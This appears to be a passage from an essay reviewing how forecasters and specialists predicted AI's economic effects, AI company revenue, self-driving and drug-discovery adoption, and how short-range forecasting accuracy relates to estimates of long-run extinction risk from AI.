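Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the whole economy by now have held up. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large changes in GDP or employment, and that none have appeared. Because most forecasters shared this view, it doesn't show whether specialists or superforecasters were more accurate. A forecaster could greatly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its short-term economic effects.

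LEAP's forecasters also underestimated how much AI would be used at work, but they probably overestimated how fast its use would grow. Todd reports that most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. LEAP had shown them a starting figure of 2% for 2024, so they were expecting use to double. That figure came from an early version of a study that later gave a midpoint of 4.1%, and growth from the revised figure was only about 40%.

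AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. According to Todd, LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

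An outdated starting figure contributed to the AI Digest group's error on revenue, but Epoch AI thinks it was not the main cause. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it rose almost fivefold. Even tripling the higher figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

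Revenue can grow this fast without much effect on national statistics. Even if all of the $100 billion came from the United States, it would equal only about a third of 1% of the country's annual output of roughly $30 trillion.

Mayland was cautious about self-driving vehicles because he thinks AI gains capabilities faster than the world puts them to use. He compares it to a battery that charges quickly but discharges more slowly. The median LEAP expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. This question resembles the XPT's climate questions more than its AI benchmark questions, because success depends on building physical things and running them at an acceptable cost. The climate results are therefore a modest reason to favour the superforecasters' estimate.

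The superforecasters weren't always more cautious about practical uses, however. They expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. The outcomes of these questions will show more clearly than benchmark results whether specialists overestimate AI's effects, but they won't be known for years.

### From short-range accuracy to long-run risk

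In the XPT, people who forecast the near future well did not have distinctive views about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that short-range skill has no connection with long-run beliefs, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to show the connection. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates is 0.2, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between accuracy scores and risk estimates is then 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1. With 169 people, the standard error is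 about 0.08, so a study of this size would probably not detect it.

Epoch AI found a similar result within a group much more focused on AI. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups may have expected similar benchmark scores but disagreed about how much those scores matter.

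Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' opinions on AI deserve little weight, because their skill at geopolitical questions may not carry over. Nobody would expect a skilled geopolitical forecaster to play better chess than a grandmaster, and forecasting AI may be closer to chess than to geopolitics. The XPT's benchmark results support this argument.

These critics also question how superforecasters use base rates. Which base rate to start from depends on whether AI is more like earlier technologies or like a more intelligent species, and participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about much the same question. Forecasters can't learn which comparison is right from practice with elections.

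The critics have a good case on AI progress, but being surprised by benchmark results doesn't show that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is right. That estimate also depends on what AI systems would try to do, how governments would respond and how well people could survive a disaster. Nobody, including AI specialists, has a record of accurate forecasts on all of these. The AI Impacts surveys that produced the date of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem also produced the often-quoted 5% risk of extinction. If a bad forecast about AI progress is a reason to doubt superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, it is also a reason to doubt that 5%.

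A forecaster can also fully correct her view of AI progress and still disagree with the specialists about extinction. Suppose that in 2022 she gave very fast AI progress a 10% chance. She put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if progress was very fast and 0.3% otherwise, for an overall risk of 0.37%, about the same as the XPT superforecasters' median. If she later becomes certain that progress is very fast, her estimate should rise to 1%, which is nearly three times her original figure but a third of the AI specialists' 3%.

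Similarly, a wide gap remained between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration even when both imagined very rapid progress. The benchmark results therefore give superforecasters who expected slow progress a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, but the size of the increase depends on what they think fast progress would lead to.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one, while a "no" would only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave it 99% against the specialists' 91%.
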